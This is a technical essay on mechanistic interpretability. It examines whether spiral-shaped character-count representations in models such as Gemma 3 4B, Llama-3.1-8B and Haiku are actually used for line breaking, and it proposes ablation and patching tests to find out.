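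Ordinary fine-tuning still did better than training on any of the geometric targets. Most of its advantage was in texts with few earlier lines. With five or more, its lead over the helix-trained model shrank to about 0.4 characters, which suggests that training on the helix improved the count more than the estimate of line width. Training on the helix evidently also disturbed other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.4% to 62.5%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 52.5% to 49.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning left both nearly unchanged.

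### Gemma's clearest spiral is in the wrong layers

In Gemma 3 4B, the curve is clearest in later layers than those where deleting it does most harm, though one would expect the two to roughly coincide if the model used the curve's bends to count. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths of 30 to 80 characters and plotted the average activations at several layers. In the early layers, the points form a line with the high counts squeezed together at one end. A smooth spiral appears only at layers 18 to 22, and by layer 26 it has extra grooves. They report that the count subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, but they mention this only in passing and give no effect sizes.

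The simplest interpretation is that Gemma relies mostly on an early, nearly straight representation of the count, and that the spiral is a by-product or serves some later purpose. But deleting anything early tends to do more damage, because more of the network depends on the result. By layer 18, the model may also have already compared the count with the line width and stored the answer in other directions. The late layers still contribute, since removing their count-related neurons slightly reduces line-break accuracy.

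What the plot shows is also a little uncertain. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe it in the text as averages of the residual stream but in the caption as averages of neuron activations, which are different quantities. Gemma 3 4B is also a difficult model to draw conclusions from, because linear probes recover its count poorly. A layer-by-layer test would have to compare the effect of deleting the count directions with the effect of deleting equally variable directions from the same layer, since deletions at layers 3 and 20 aren't otherwise comparable.

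### A curve that becomes useful as it forms

The mismatch in Gemma is between layers of a finished model. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026), instead followed a small transformer through training on synthetic text with one fixed line width. The model's line-break predictions became good fairly abruptly, at about the time an ordered curve for the character count appeared. Deleting the count subspace early in training had no effect, but as the curve formed and approached its final shape, the same deletion did more and more harm and made line breaks less likely.

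The count curve and its usefulness to the model developed together, which is some evidence against the idea that the curve is a passive trace of the text. A passive trace could appear well before the model had any use for it, and deleting it could remain harmless throughout.

But a straight code would have given the same result. With or without ripples, deleting a subspace that doesn't yet contain a count should do nothing, and deleting it later should do more harm as the count gets more accurate. The task is also simpler than Haiku's because the line width is fixed. The model doesn't have to compare its count with a width that changes from text to text, so a threshold on a single direction along which the count rises steadily could be enough. If ripples appeared in such a model anyway, they would be worth deleting separately, because the need to rotate one curve onto another couldn't explain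 them.

### Steering along other curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that such curves are real. It describes them as "not merely geometric artifacts" and supports this by moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations along curves for temperature, age, year, colour and day of the week. The experiments don't include character counts.

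They ran PCA on activations from layer 19 and kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance. They divided the range of each concept into 5 to 10 bins and averaged the points in each bin. Then they moved the activation of one prompt in small straight steps from each average to the next and recorded the probabilities of certain next words, such as words from "freezing" to "burning" for a sentence about the temperature outside. The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

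This is good evidence that Llama uses the ordered representation and that the curve isn't entirely an accident of plotting. It's much weaker evidence about the bends. If temperature lay along a straight line, moving from the average for cold to the average for hot would also pass through the right words in the right order. The tracked words are also too coarse to show small errors. For years, they were the first two digits, from 17 to 21, so the test couldn't detect a loss of precision within a century.

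The experiment would be more informative if the researchers moved the activation first along the curve and then along the straight line between its ends. If intermediate temperatures appeared only on the first path, the model would be using the bends, or at least could not decode a temperature from points far from the curve. If both paths gave the same words, moving in the overall direction would be enough to change the temperature the model writes.

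### Two ways to misread an intervention

Changing a subspace can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Bassi and Tomar mention this caveat about their patching experiments and credit it to Makelov and colleagues, who called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues have published a reply disputing Makelov and colleagues' arguments.

A two-direction example shows how it could happen. Suppose the count changes the activations only along direction u₁, which later layers ignore. Later layers do respond to a perpendicular direction u₂, but the count never affects it. A researcher patches the direction halfway between them, v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. If two inputs differ by Δ along u₁, copying the coordinate along v from one to the other changes the activation by

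(Δ/2) u₁ + (Δ/2) u₂.

The second term changes the output, so the researcher would conclude that v carries the count to the later layers, although in normal operation no information about the count reaches those layers through v.

The substitutions in Haiku are fairly safe from this problem. The principal components of the count means contain only directions in which those means differ, so they can't include any of u₂. Directions that come from training, such as probes, could include some of it. Deleting or patching single components carries a different risk. The result may be a vector that the model never produces, with slow coordinates for one count and fast coordinates for another, and the model could fail for that reason alone.

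It is also a mistake to treat a drop in probe accuracy as a change in behaviour. Bassi and Tomar swapped the top three components of the means between tokens that had different values of an ordered quantity, such as indentation or position in a table. In Gemma-2-2B, the accuracy of a probe for the table column fell by 74 percentage points from 92%, while swapping random directions changed it by less than 0.1 points. They say this shows where the information is concentrated, not that the model's output depends on it.

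A large drop is almost inevitable in this design. The components are the directions in which the averages for different values differ most, and a probe needs such differences to tell the values apart. The representation of number size, whose averages follow no clear order, also produced large drops.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for Llama's helix frame. Deleting a probe's own direction makes its output the same for every token, so the output no longer gives any information about the count. Yet after the deletion, Llama still broke lines almost normally within the usual range of widths.

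### Changing one component at a time

Slow and fast waves should have different effects on the model's errors, so a test of the ripples has to remove them separately.

The code with three equal pairs of waves, which complete one, two and three cycles in 150 characters, illustrates the expected effect of deleting a pair. Each pair holds a third of the variance, so deleting any one of them removes the same amount of variance. The table gives the share of the squared distance between two counts that remains after each deletion.

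| Deleted pair | Left between neighbouring counts | Left between counts 56 apart |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 93% | 43% |
| Two cycles | 71% | 66% |
| Three cycles | 36% | 91% |

If the complete code gave typical errors of five characters, deleting the three-cycle pair would raise them to about 8.4, while deleting the one-cycle pair would raise them only to 5.2. But without the one-cycle pair, the model would be much more likely to confuse counts 56 characters apart, and it would sometimes break a line in the middle.

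In a real model the slow components hold more variance than the fast ones, so deleting each wouldn't be a fair comparison. The researcher can instead shrink the slow components just enough to move the activations as far, on average, as deleting the fast ones does. If the slow pair has ten times the variance of the fast pair, its coordinates should shrink by about 32%. A second control would use directions unrelated to the count. To find them, the researcher subtracts each count's mean from the activations, runs PCA on what remains, and picks components that lie outside the count subspace and have the same total variance as the fast components.

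The errors have to be measured separately for near and far counts. At each word boundary, the margin is the number of characters that would be left on the line after the next word, so a margin of −2 means the word overruns by two. The researcher would plot the probability of a line break at every word boundary against the margin. Losing fine resolution would flatten this curve around zero, while confusing distant counts would add unwanted breaks at large positive margins.

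Todd and colleagues can't make this distinction with the average error they use. Breaking one line in 50 100 characters too early adds two characters to the average, while misjudging the end of one line in five by three characters adds only 0.6. The original Llama model breaks quite a few lines 40 to 100 characters early, and these gross failures account for most of its average. Deleting the ripples could therefore do real harm without changing the average much.

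The explanations predict different results:

| What the researcher deletes | Packed count whose ripples the model uses | Smooth band over more dimensions | Count read from slow directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast components within the top six | Near errors rise sharply | Near errors rise less | No change |
| Slow components | Mainly far errors rise | Mainly far errors rise | Near and far errors rise |
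| Everything in the count means outside the top six | No change | Near errors rise slightly | No change |

The first column is the compression account. The second is the mildest version of the artifact view, in which a wide band rings only after PCA removes its fast waves. The top components are still useful on this view, so showing that the model needs them wouldn't refute it. The two accounts differ in the bottom row. In the bell-curve code whose top six components hold 95% of the variance, the remaining 5% provides 23% of the squared distance between neighbouring counts. Deleting that 5% would make near errors about 14% larger, so the experiment would need a lot of text to detect the effect.

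The inheritance view is compatible with any of the columns, but the last would be a serious problem for the compression account.

Deletion produces vectors that no real count has, so a small shift would be a good second test. At a count of 42, the researcher could give the fast waves the values they have at 47 and leave the slow wave unchanged. If a boundary head gives the three equal pairs the same weight, this should move the apparent count by about 4.6 characters, and shifting only the slow wave should move it by about 0.4. If the model uses only the slow wave, the first shift should leave the count unchanged and the second should move it by the full five characters. Both shifts keep the vectors close to the real curve, so the result is less likely to be due to an unfamiliar input.

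Both tests would have to cover several layers. A change at one layer might have little effect because later heads can recount the characters from the token lengths. Making the same change at every layer up to the boundary heads would prevent this. Llama-3.1-8B is the obvious model to start with, although its fast components are so small that a null result there would be weak evidence about Haiku.
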